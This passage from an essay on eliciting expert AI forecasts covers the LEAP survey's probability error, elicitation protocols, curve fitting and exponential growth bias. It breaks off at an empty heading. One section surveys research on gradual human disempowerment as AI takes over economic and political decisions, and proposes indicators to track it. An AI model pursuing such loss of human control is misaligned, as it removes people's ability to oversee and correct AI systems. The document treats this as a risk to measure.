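The earlier question described three scenarios for AI capabilities at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, AI can write prize-winning novels and reduce years of research to months or even days. Respondents predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match in December 2030. The average expert answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. The report published in November 2025 presented these numbers as the chance of each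 scenario.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected that the survey's report had left out the words "best matching". A scenario can be the closest of three without coming true in full. Bouchard later added that a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate expected to win 55% of the vote could have an 80% chance of winning.

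In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal describes raising the second objection with the institute, which corrected the report by early December. The report now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The difference can be large. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a probability p, and expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and a share b to choose it if not. Then

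expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

If p is 23%, a is 90% and b is 20%, figures that titotal uses to make a similar point, the expected share is 36%. If an expert with the same values of a and b answered 23%, they would be giving rapid progress only about a 4% chance. An expert's answer equals their probability of rapid progress if they expect the whole panel to agree and to be right.

Nobody knows how many respondents understood the question. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, said he had misread it, and a footnote in the original report also described it wrongly. So even with the text corrected, the 23% is not a usable measure of what experts expect from AI. As titotal acknowledges, the mistake concerned one question out of 18 and did not undermine the rest of the report.

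Ezra Karger, a co-author of the report, defended asking about the panel because organizers can score the answers. Also, a respondent who will choose "rapid" whatever happens can still predict accurately what others will say. But titotal replied that one question cannot separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the panel. A better survey would first ask for the respondent's own probability of each scenario, then for the chance that each will be the panel's most common choice. The extra question would take little time, and the organizers could still score the answers about the panel.

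Bouchard also thought the slow scenario too ambitious, since it included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Another of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covered even slower outcomes, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. But the choice of scenarios may have led people to expect more progress. LEAP could test this by offering half the respondents a fourth scenario with almost no progress.

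### Losses of influence that indicators may miss

Even an indicator that passes the practical tests may miss the change that matters most. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human labor and thinking. Strikes work only while employers need workers, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. GDP could grow quickly, crime could fall and public services could improve while this happens, so correct forecasts of all three would not reveal the loss of influence.

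Asking for a date would not solve this, because there may be no particular day on which people lose control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how people could lose it through many local, often sensible decisions to delegate. People also disagree about what to measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that judging such a loss involves deciding which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

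Kulveit and colleagues accept that there is no outside reference point, but they propose several indicators. Besides labor's share of GDP, they suggest AI's share, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. For culture and politics, they suggest the proportion of popular content that people create and the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether citizens can understand it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) offers another partial measure by looking for disempowerment in people's real use of language models.

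Each of these indicators could change for harmless reasons. Laws might get longer because lawmakers want to close loopholes, and labor's share might fall because of trade. But if labor's share fell while unsupervised AI spending rose and people created less of what others read and watched, a loss of influence would become a more likely explanation. So experts would need to forecast how the indicators will move together as well as where each will end up.

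This approach could also help people who doubt the whole idea. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), for example, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and another gradual one. Doubters and believers could forecast the same indicators and see where their expectations differ.

However, several indicators can all miss the same change. If managers approve whatever an AI system recommends, company records will still list people as the decision-makers. The most relevant measures may also be the hardest to obtain. Data on labor's share of income go back more than a century, but no one can forecast the fraction of corporate decisions made mainly by AI until someone defines such decisions and starts counting them.

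## Eliciting quantiles for fixed dates, step by step

In July 2014, five health experts met to estimate how many long-term conditions, such as diabetes and heart disease, people aged 85 and over in the UK would have in 2035. The Department of Health wanted the figure to help plan its future workforce. Tony O'Hagan, the statistician who ran the meeting, describes it in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019). He used the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which he developed with Jeremy Oakley. The same steps work for a level question about AI.

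### Working through one question

Much of the work comes before anyone gives a number. The organizers collect the relevant evidence in a dossier and ask the experts to add anything missing. People rely on evidence that comes easily to mind, which is often recent or their own, and the dossier reminds them of the rest. The experts also agree on an exact definition of the quantity and practice by estimating a different one. In 2014 this took all morning, and work on the estimate began at 2:15 p.m.

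Experts need the practice. When the European Food Safety Authority first tried one remote method, it emailed the experts detailed instructions, and their answers showed that they had either not read or not understood the instructions.

Each expert then writes down a few values privately. For the share of US work hours assisted by AI at the end of 2030, the steps might go like this:

1. Give the lowest and highest plausible values, say 3% and 60%. The facilitator asks the expert to imagine hearing that the true figure was 62%. An expert who would believe the report, and not suspect a mistake, should raise the upper limit.
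2. Choose the median, say 18%.
3. Split each half into two equally likely parts. The expert might split the lower half at 9% and the upper half at 28%.
4. Test the values against each other. Would the expert rather bet on a share below 9% or on one between 9% and 18%? Anyone with a preference should move the 9%.

The limits come first because people tend to stay too close to whatever number they start from. O'Hagan asked roughly 180 people on his courses how likely it was that England and Wales had more than 8 million Muslims, and how likely it was that they had more than 2 million. Those who got the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities, on average, for both figures. In SHELF every number comes from the expert, and the two limits pull the median in opposite directions. O'Hagan expects the pulls to roughly cancel out, but he bases this on reasoning, not an experiment.

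The expert then gets feedback on what their values imply. MaRDI's *SHELF*, a catalog entry for the framework's software, describes how the program fits a curve to the expert's few values and reports the probabilities and percentiles the curve implies. O'Hagan's *SHELF* recommends MATCH, an online tool that redraws the curve whenever the expert changes a value. An expert who was happy with 9%, 18% and 28% may be surprised that they imply a 5% chance of AI assisting nearly half of all work hours, and may want to revise them.

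The experts then see each other's answers and discuss them. In SHELF they then agree on one distribution for the group, while the IDEA protocol (short for "Investigate", "Discuss", "Estimate" and "Aggregate") lets them keep disagreeing. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* that the discussion is for sharing evidence and clearing up misunderstandings, and that each expert then gives a second private estimate. In their example, a group estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a reef. The average first estimate was 10.16, although all but one of the experts had said 0.50 or less. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true value of 0.14. One example can't show how often discussion helps, but discussion is an easy way to catch an error that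 would otherwise dominate the average.

The two methods differ on when experts should see the evidence. SHELF presents it at the start, while Hemming and colleagues prefer to withhold background data until after the first estimates, so that experts don't anchor on it. For AI indicators, experts probably need to see at least the current value first. Few experts know what share of work hours a particular survey found, and without that figure they would partly be guessing the present value. But a wrong starting figure can affect the whole panel, as LEAP's outdated 2% baseline showed.

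Experts should also write down their reasons. One LEAP respondent asked whether a brief that would take five hours to write, but that AI finishes in 30 minutes, counts as half an hour of assisted work or five hours. Two experts who agree about the future of AI could give quite different numbers if they answer that question differently. LEAP dropped a question about AI in classrooms from its analysis because respondents had read it in opposite ways, which would have looked like ordinary disagreement from the numbers alone.

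### Four ways to get the numbers

The steps above split the range into equally likely parts, so experts don't have to think about percentages. They only need to judge whether two outcomes are equally likely. A variant uses tertiles, two values that divide the range into three equally likely parts. For the expert above, these would be roughly 12% and 24%. The UK government's *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* covers both methods and calls the first bisection. Both require training because neither comes naturally to people new to the idea.

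Experts find it easier to place counters in bins, which is called the roulette method. The organizers divide the plausible range into about ten bins, and the expert puts more counters where the outcome is more likely. With 20 counters, each stands for a 5% chance. But people tend to spread counters too evenly, so the choice of bins affects the answer. O'Hagan asked course participants how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. A single bin for everything below 60 received an average probability of 7.7%, but the total rose to 10.4% when he split that bin in two. The sample was small, but the result fits earlier research. People are also tempted to arrange the counters into a pleasing shape. SHELF's own guidance recommends quartiles or tertiles instead.

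The IDEA protocol asks for the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident the expert is, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the first two. Experts can answer in familiar language, and Hemming and colleagues cite research in which choosing their own confidence level made people less overconfident. To compare experts who chose different levels, the analyst stretches or shrinks each range to a common one:

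new lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C

new upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C

Here L is the lowest value, B is the best guess, U is the highest value, C is the expert's confidence and S is the common level. Suppose an expert gives 9%, 18% and 28% with 50% confidence. For a 90% range, S/C is 1.8, so the limits become 1.8% and 36%. The weakness is that nobody tells the expert whether "best guess" means the median, the mean or the most likely value, which differ when a distribution is lopsided. Hemming and colleagues say the basic protocol was not designed to produce a full distribution.

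LEAP asks for set quantiles, which are the same values as in the bisection method, but the expert has to work from the percentages. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* compares quantiles with bins, using 1,147 people and 36 questions. For each question, participants gave five quantiles (5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%) and divided probability among five bins. Their accuracy was more consistent from question to question with quantiles, so organizers needed fewer questions to identify good forecasters. But participants also made more errors and showed more signs of confusion with quantiles.

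Nobody has shown which complete procedure is most accurate. O'Hagan points out that a proper test would need many real experts, assigned at random to different methods, and questions whose answers later become known. AI surveys could include such a test, because they have hundreds of participants and ask about indicators whose values will be known within months. Until someone runs one, asking experts to divide the range into equally likely parts seems best for a small group with a facilitator. Asking for set quantiles suits a large online panel, if the form explains them and catches mistakes.

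### How LEAP does it

LEAP's experts answer online and on their own. Murphy and colleagues report that 339 of them completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also took part.

The organizers looked for experts policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited AI researchers, economists who study technology, contributors to leading models and staff at policy institutes. They also asked each invitee to suggest two colleagues who would largely agree with them and two who would largely disagree.

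People who accept such an invitation may differ from those who decline. About 28% of the respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to improve the world, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the main results hardly changed. But reweighting can correct only for recorded characteristics. If people who find AI exciting are more likely to join, and their age, job and affiliations don't reveal that excitement, the weighted results will still overrepresent their views.

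Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, or about $167 per survey, and take a median of 44 minutes on each. Superforecasters receive half as much and take a median of 90 minutes. Members of the public earn $8 and take 29 minutes.

For each question, respondents see background information, past data, the rule that will settle the answer and an explanation of quantiles. They enter their forecasts by typing or by dragging points on a chart. The work-hours question asks for three quantiles at each of three dates, nine numbers in all, and a written reason. Experts spend a median of seven to nine minutes on a question, compared with most of an afternoon for SHELF's experts. The shorter figure excludes time spent away from the page looking things up.

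The organizers award prizes for accuracy and for the best written reasons. They measure accuracy with scoring rules under which people do best, on average, by stating what they believe. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for top performers can encourage people to give forecasts more extreme than their beliefs.

LEAP asks for its three quantiles directly, without first asking for plausible limits or holding a second round after discussion. Respondents can edit their answers for a short time, but most revision happens when the organizers repeat a question. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute again asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, using a scale on which credit cards rank at level 7 and the rise of humans at level 10. About three quarters of those who had answered nine months earlier stayed within one level of their first forecast. When forecasts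 did change, the organizers couldn't tell whether respondents had reconsidered the question or were responding to news from those nine months, a problem that a second round on the same afternoon avoids.

### Filling in the rest of the distribution

Half of the probability lies outside the range between the 25% and 75% quantiles. To estimate how that half is spread, analysts choose a family of curves and find the curve that comes closest to the expert's answers. LEAP uses a beta distribution for quantities with both a lower and an upper limit, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution for those with only one. It fits the curve by least squares, minimizing the sum of the squared differences between the stated and fitted quantiles.

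Take 9%, 18% and 28% as one expert's answers for work hours in 2030. A beta distribution with parameters 1.5 and 6 comes close to all three. So does a lognormal distribution, which people often use for quantities that grow by multiplication:

| | 25% quantile | Median | 75% quantile | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's answers | 9% | 18% | 28% | not asked |
| Beta | 9.3% | 17.3% | 28.1% | 47% |
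| Lognormal | 10.0% | 16.8% | 28.3% | 60% |

In the middle of the distribution, both curves stay within 1.2 percentage points of the expert's answers, but at the 95% quantile they are 13 points apart. The share has a 5% chance of exceeding 60% under the lognormal, but only about a 1% chance under the beta. The expert gave neither number, so the difference comes entirely from the analyst's choice of curve.

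A curve can fit closely in the middle and still have the wrong tails. A normal distribution comes within 0.4 points of all three answers, closer than either curve in the table, but it gives almost a 10% chance that the share of work hours will be below zero. The lognormal gives about a 1% chance of a share above 100%, which is also impossible. IDEA's stretching rule puts the upper end of the 90% range at 36%, lower than any of these curves do. Hemming and colleagues use that rule mainly so that experts can compare their ranges during the discussion, and it is good enough for that.

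Organizers can use such differences to decide whether to ask about the tails. If a ministry would set the same training budget whether the 95% quantile was 36% or 60%, the three middle quantiles are enough. But if it is designing an unemployment fund that has to cover all but the worst 5% of outcomes, the size of the fund depends on the 95% quantile, so the ministry should ask the expert for it.

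The answer may still be poor, because people have trouble judging small probabilities. O'Hagan asked course participants how long a taxi driver should allow for a trip to Heathrow Airport. Some first gave a time they were 95% confident would be enough, and others a time they were almost sure would be enough. Both groups' answers averaged about 90 minutes. This was another small sample, but it suggests that people hear "95%" as simply "very likely".

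One remedy is to ask about the tail in two ways. After giving a 95% quantile, the expert could also estimate the chance that AI will assist more than half of all work hours. That chance is 3.5% under the beta distribution and 8% under the lognormal, so the answer would also help the analyst choose between them. If the expert's two answers conflict, the analyst should show the expert the conflict so that the expert can resolve it.

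### Checking the answers

The simplest check is that the quantiles are in order, since the 25% quantile can't be higher than the median. Some people new to quantiles enter numbers that rise and then fall, as if drawing a bell curve. LEAP's form rejects such answers, and if one gets through during later editing, the organizers drop that person's forecast for the question.

Values also have to be possible. LEAP moves any percentage below zero or above 100 to the nearest limit. For FrontierMath, it raised forecasts below 19% to 19%, the record at the time. Its checks changed or removed fewer than 1% of forecasts.

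When a survey asks about a record, the lowest possible answer can rise while the survey is open. After METR published its new time-horizon result during LEAP's spring 2026 survey, at least half of the public's median forecasts for the end of the year were below a level AI had already reached.

Some mistakes pass both checks. For example, an expert who means 18% might type 0.18 in a field that expects a percentage, and 0.18% is a possible share. Hemming and colleagues advise asking experts about apparent errors, including wrong units. Asking is safer than correcting the answers without telling the expert.

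Ranges should usually widen with the horizon, because more can happen in five years than in two. LEAP's median 25% and 75% quantiles for work hours were 2.5% and 6% for the end of 2025, 5% and 14% for 2027, and 9% and 28% for 2030. The gap grows from 3.5 points to 19, but much of that is because the share is growing. The ratio of the upper value to the lower one is a better guide in this case. It rises from 2.4 in 2025 to 2.8 in 2027 and 3.1 in 2030, so uncertainty does increase, though more slowly than the gap does. A range that narrows isn't always a mistake. Someone who expects a benchmark score to be close to 100% by 2035 may be surer about that year than about 2028.

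The last check compares levels with dates and rates. An expert whose median share for the end of 2030 is 18% can't consistently give 2032 as their median date for first reaching 18%. Rates allow more leeway, but if the same expert gives a median of 8% for 2027 and growth of 10% a year, the share would be less than 11% in 2030, and someone should ask which answer they stand by.

A survey form could do this arithmetic immediately and show the result. LEAP's experts could then have explained why they expected METR's time horizon to grow so slowly after 2026, or changed one of their answers. The organizers should save the original answers before showing the result, because some experts will make their answers agree by changing the better one.

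## Asking about rates of change, and the underestimation of compound growth

LEAP's experts gave a level and a date for METR's time horizon, but nobody asked them how fast it would grow between the two. A direct question would have shown whether they really expected a slowdown. Organizers who want to ask about growth have to choose among several ways to express a rate, and they can't rely on experts to work out in their heads what level a given rate would produce.

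### Converting one rate into another

The AI Digest survey asked what the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would be at the end of 2025. Annualized revenue is the current pace of sales scaled up to a full year. According to Epoch AI, the combined figure rose from about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 to $30.4 billion a year later.

The growth factor is the final value divided by the starting value, here 4.75. The growth rate is the growth factor minus one, or 375% a year. The doubling time, calculated in the same way as for METR's time horizon, was 5.3 months. This table compares the actual growth with two slower rates:

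| | Growth factor | Growth rate | Doubling time | Revenue, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling in a year | 2 | 100% | 12 months | $12.8 billion |
| Tripling in a year | 3 | 200% | 7.6 months | $19.2 billion |
| Actual growth | 4.75 | 375% | 5.3 months | $30.4 billion |

These measures are easy to confuse. An expert who writes "300%" could mean that revenue will triple or quadruple, so it is safer to ask how many times as large revenue will be. Because growth compounds, a yearly rate of 375% is equivalent to a quarterly rate of 48%. Dividing 375% by four gives about 94%, but revenue that grew by 94% every quarter would be 14 times as large after a year.

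*Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) suggests using the rule of 72, which estimates doubling time by dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate. For the share of US work hours assisted by AI, growing at about 30% a year, the rule gives 2.4 years, and the true figure is 2.6. For AI revenue it gives 2.3 months, less than half the true figure, because the rule works only for fairly slow growth.

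The size of a speed-up depends on how growth is measured. Suppose AI revenue had been tripling every year before 2025. Growth in 2025 was then 1.4 times as fast as before if judged by doubling times, and 1.9 times as fast if judged by growth rates. The gap widens for larger speed-ups. If something grows tenfold in a year, then growing three times as fast means growing tenfold every four months, which is a thousandfold a year, not thirtyfold. Organizers can avoid the ambiguity by asking how long it will take to make the progress that used to take a year.

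### How badly people judge compound growth

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate where compound growth leads. In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the start of a growing series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to continue it by intuition. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the participants estimated less than half the correct value, and two thirds estimated less than a tenth of it.

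The participants did seem to understand that the series grew by multiplication, but they multiplied by far too little. Wagenaar and Sagaria could describe the answers with a simple formula:

expected growth factor = (true growth factor)^β

Someone with no bias has a β of 1. According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, β was typically below 0.2. At 0.2, a person would expect only 2.5-fold growth in a quantity that is about to grow a hundredfold. The full formula also multiplies the result by a second number, usually 1 or slightly more. A longer series did not improve the answers, so giving experts more history is unlikely to be enough to correct the bias.

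Researchers studied the bias during the COVID-19 pandemic, when growth was in the news every day. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports a study in March 2020 that asked people to guess the number of cases on each of the previous five days. The average guesses rose in almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated growth over the period by 45.7%. People were estimating past cases rather than forecasting, so even an expert's impression of recent growth may be wrong.

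Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested whether wording helps. They recruited 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering, and told them that 974 people in a country had caught a disease. Some students saw the growth as a daily percentage and others as a doubling time. Some had to say how many people would have caught it after 30 days, and others how long it would take to reach a million. Schonger and Sele asked everyone to answer without a calculator:

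| Growth given as | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

Giving the growth as a doubling time helped a great deal, although two thirds of the students still answered too low. Asking how long cases would take to reach a million helped even more, probably because going from 974 to a million takes about ten doublings, and multiplying ten by three days is easier than doubling 974 ten times. Students also did well with slower growth, so luck doesn't explain the result, even though a month is an obvious guess. When cases doubled every eight days, the median answer was 80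 days, which was correct.

This supports date questions, but only when people already know the growth rate, and LEAP's experts had to judge it themselves. Even so, exponential growth bias is a poor explanation for the slowdown their answers implied, because there was little compounding to misjudge. The horizon had to double only about once by the end of 2026, and then a little more than once to reach eight hours.

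### Why analysts can't simply correct for the bias

If everyone had the same bias, analysts could adjust the answers afterwards. Economists have proposed two models that could be used this way, both of which Schonger and Sele describe. Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman (2009), in work on household finance, used the formula above without its extra multiplier. Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff (2016) treated a person's expectation as a mixture of true compound growth and a straight line:

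expected value = α × (value with compounding) + (1 − α) × (value without compounding)

An α of 1 means no bias, and an α of 0 means the person ignores compounding entirely. Someone with an α of 0 would expect 974 cases growing at 26% a day to reach about 8,600 after 30 days. The students' median estimate was not much higher, at 15,000.

But neither model fits both growth rates in the experiment with a single parameter value. The median answer at 26% a day implies a β of 0.39. At 9% a day, the correct answer was 12,923 and the median was 5,000, which implies a β of 0.63. In Levy and Tasoff's model, α is less than 0.01 for the faster growth and 0.15 for the slower. A correction that works for one indicator would therefore be wrong for another growing at a different rate.

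People are even worse at estimating how much a lower growth rate would change the outcome. Schonger and Sele's students also estimated how many infections a country would avoid in 30 days by cutting daily growth from 26% to 9%. The correct answer was about 986,000, but the median answer was 8,600 among students who saw percentages and 82,000 among those who saw doubling times. More than half gave a number smaller than the difference between their own estimates for the two growth rates. An expert asked how much a policy would reduce AI computing power by 2030 faces the same difficulty. It is safer to ask for the levels with and without the policy, then subtract.

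### Expertise and graphs

Knowing about the bias isn't enough to avoid it. In the two groups that estimated case numbers, 83% of the students who saw percentages and 91% of those who saw doubling times thought most other participants had answered too low, yet most of these students had answered too low themselves. Many were studying law, medicine or architecture, so being well educated did not prevent the error. AI researchers work with growth curves far more often and may do better, particularly if they calculate the answer, but these results can't show how much better.

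Organizers should build the growth calculation into the survey form for everyone, rather than leave experts to decide whether they need a calculator. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) offered people help with the arithmetic in growth problems. The amount people would pay for this help had little to do with how much it would benefit them.

Showing growth on a graph with a logarithmic scale can also help. Each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same number, so steady compound growth appears as a straight line. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) found that 521 people extending trends in scatterplots were precise and largely unbiased when the trend was linear. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, an experiment with 122 people during the pandemic, participants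 underestimated growth most on ordinary scales, while some of their predictions on logarithmic scales were close to the true values.

Another remedy is to ask about the inverse of the indicator, which falls as the indicator grows. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that people made much smaller errors with decreasing series, and that about a quarter of them gave the statistically correct answer when the series consisted of numbers. For AI revenue, an organizer could ask how many days the companies need to earn $1 billion. That figure fell from 57 days at the end of 2024 to 12 a year later.

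### Bad arithmetic or too low a rate

Asking experts for both the growth rate and the final level shows whether a low forecast comes from expecting too little growth or from failing to compound it. Suppose an indicator will triple every year for three years, and so end up 27 times as large. One expert correctly expects growth of 200% a year but adds 200% of the starting value each time, and answers that it will be 7 times as large. Another compounds correctly but expects the indicator only to double each year, and answers 8 times. Their forecasts are almost the same, so the levels alone wouldn't show that the first expert needs help with the calculation and the second needs better evidence about growth.

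The AI Digest's respondents mostly underestimated the growth rate of AI company revenue. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, about half the actual figure. Many of them doubled or tripled the starting figure, which takes a single multiplication and so leaves almost no room for a compounding error.

The outdated baseline of $4.7 billion probably accounts for less than half of the shortfall. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times that baseline, and the same multiple of the correct baseline would have given only about $22 billion. A respondent who noticed that the baseline was old and allowed for 16 months of growth would have forecast $16 billion if they expected revenue to grow 2.5-fold a year, so their whole error would have come from underestimating the growth rate.

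Epoch AI also considered whether respondents had mistaken annualized revenue for total 2025 revenue, which would be lower in a year of fast growth. Of 33 people who explained their forecasts, nine referred to annualized revenue and two to the full year's total. The other 22 gave explanations too vague to classify. As Eli Lifland pointed out, the survey's figures were annualized, so anyone who multiplied them would have forecast the right quantity anyway.

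The respondents were also overconfident. Some gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome, but only 57.7% of the 111 valid ranges for revenue contained it, the lowest share for any of the survey's seven numerical questions. Calculating compound growth correctly would not have fixed this, because a range based on growth of two to three times a year doesn't reach $30 billion from either baseline.

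Todd says he made both kinds of error in his own forecasts. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster AI progress that began in 2024 would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a sensible response to uncertainty, but the faster trend continued and the forecasts were too low. He also hadn't fully understood that, on a logarithmic scale, a benchmark score rising from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one rising from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and that his forecasts then became more accurate.

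### Rate questions that AI experts have answered

ESPAI asks AI researchers whether their own area progressed faster in the first or the second half of their time working in it. In 2023, 60% chose the second half and 17% the first, according to Grace and colleagues. The question asks about the past, which people know better than the future, but the answers show only the direction of the change. A researcher would choose the second half whether progress was 10% faster or ten times faster. The periods compared also differed between respondents, and the median time in an area was only five years.

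In another ESPAI question, on explosive growth, respondents assume that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people will exist, then estimate how likely it is that global technological improvement will become dramatically faster as a result, "e.g. by a factor of ten". AI Impacts reports that the median answer in 2023 was 20% within two years of such AI and 80% within thirty. The medians in 2016 and 2022 were the same. They could stay the same while the expected date for such AI moved earlier, because respondents are told to assume that it arrives.

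A different group judged the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. Of the 299 people who answered, 29% thought it likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

These answers show that many researchers take explosive growth seriously, but organizers would struggle to score the answers because nobody publishes a measure of "the rate of global technological improvement". One respondent might think of patents and another of economic growth, so the two could give the same probability while expecting quite different futures.

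In a 2025 pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR tried to define a speed-up more exactly by using "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train AI with improvements in the methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and better methods halve the computing power needed for a given performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. METR asked for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow at least as much, proportionally, as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Matching that growth would mean effective compute was doubling three times as fast.

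The median was 20% among eight people with experience of AI research or of forecasting AI, and 8% among ten superforecasters. When asked to assume that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters raised their median to 18%, while the experts' median hardly changed, at 20.5%. With so few participants, one or two different people could have changed these medians considerably.

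Even with a careful definition, METR saw signs that participants understood the question in different ways. The experts generally thought a threefold speed-up implied AGI, while the superforecasters were divided. Effective compute is also hard to measure across models of very different ability, so the question relied on an imaginary panel of experts to judge how much more useful one model was than another.

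The pilot's question also covered only one threshold, so it could not distinguish a respondent who was certain of a twofold speed-up from one who expected none. An organizer could instead ask how many months it will take to make as much progress as in an average year between 2018 and 2024, and have respondents answer in quantiles. An answer of six months would mean a twofold speed-up, and four months a threefold one.

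A November 2026 survey by OpenAI used a similar idea. It asked 250 people to imagine an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI, then estimate how much sooner it would come with AI (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery*, 2026). The survey was part of *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of how scientists use ChatGPT. Years are easier to picture than a rate of technological improvement, but the answers can't be checked because nobody will ever observe how long the discovery would have taken without AI.

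### Experts against trend lines

If experts tend to expect too little growth, continuing the past trend might work better. This can be tested on energy technologies, which have long cost records and years of expert cost forecasts. Jing Meng, Rupert Way and colleagues (2021) checked expert forecasts and statistical models' forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. The models extended past cost trends, either over time or as the amount installed grew. The models generally did better than the experts, but both underestimated progress in almost all the technologies.

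This is a good reason to show experts the trend before they answer. It is a weaker reason to replace experts with a trend line, since six technologies is a small sample and energy equipment costs may behave differently from AI revenue. The forecast also depends on which stretch of the past the analyst extends. Todd's forecasts suffered because extending the older AI trend gave quite different results from extending the newer one.

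The opposite risk is extrapolating growth that is about to level off. If the three companies' revenue kept growing 4.75-fold a year, it would pass $70 trillion by the end of 2030, more than twice the size of the US economy in 2025. Some of the AI Digest's respondents forecast a SWE-bench Verified score close to the benchmark's practical limit of around 90%, arguing that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. The median forecast was 88%, but the best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%.

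Doubling times could add to this risk, because they suggest that the doubling will continue. In Schonger and Sele's experiment, students who learned that cases doubled every eight days gave a median answer of 15,000, a small overestimate of the correct answer, 13,105. The median from students who saw a percentage was 5,000, a much larger error but an underestimate.

### Asking for the rate and showing the level

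An organizer can reduce both risks by asking for the rate first and then showing the expert what it implies. For the share of US work hours assisted by AI, the steps could be:

1. Show the latest value and the recent trend. The share was 6.3% in mid-2026 and had been doubling about every two and a half years.
2. Ask how many times as large the share will be at the end of 2030, with a 25% quantile, a median and a 75% quantile. Suppose the expert's median is 3.
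3. Show the level that this implies, about 19%, on both an ordinary and a logarithmic graph. Show the pace as well, which is 28% a year, or doubling every 2.8 years.
4. Let the expert change either the multiple or the level, and recalculate the other.

Asking for a multiple is better than asking for a doubling time, because a share that stays flat or falls has no doubling time. Multiples also make impossible answers easy to catch. If the expert answers 20, the form will show a share of 126%.

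The expert should give growth as a multiple of today's value at each forecast date, rather than separately for each year. Because today's value is known, each quantile for the multiple converts directly into the same quantile for the level. Yearly quantiles can't simply be multiplied. If an expert gives quartiles of 2 and 4 for the growth factor in each of two years, multiplying them gives 4 and 16 for the whole period. But if growth in each year is independent, two unusually fast years in a row are less likely than one, and the correct quartiles are about 4.9 and 13 (assuming a lognormal distribution).

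The last step could reintroduce the bias. An expert who sees a surprisingly high level may lower the rate only because the number looks too big, the same intuition that misled the students in Switzerland. The form should therefore ask what would slow the growth. An expert might reply that most of the people whose jobs suit AI already use it, a reason others can examine. If the expert can't name a cause, the first answer may well be better. Scoring both answers once the outcome is known would show whether the revisions helped.

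## Ranges that are too narrow and scales that steer the answer

The AI Digest's respondents gave 80% ranges for AI company revenue that missed the outcome far too often. Psychologists call this overprecision, which means that the ranges are too narrow for the confidence attached to them. They detect it by measuring coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges. If an expert gives 80% ranges for twenty indicators, about 16 of the outcomes should fall inside them. If only nine do, coverage is 45%.

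Measuring coverage takes many questions. On a set of ten, even someone whose 50% ranges are perfectly calibrated will capture either fewer than three outcomes or more than seven about one time in nine. Adding respondents doesn't make up for having few questions, because people's errors tend to be correlated. The AI Digest's many ranges for revenue, for example, were all tested against the same outcome.

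If the only problem with a set of ranges is that they are too narrow, the true values should fall above them about as often as below. The revenue forecasts were mostly too low, so many of those respondents needed a higher forecast as well as a wider range.

### How narrow the ranges are

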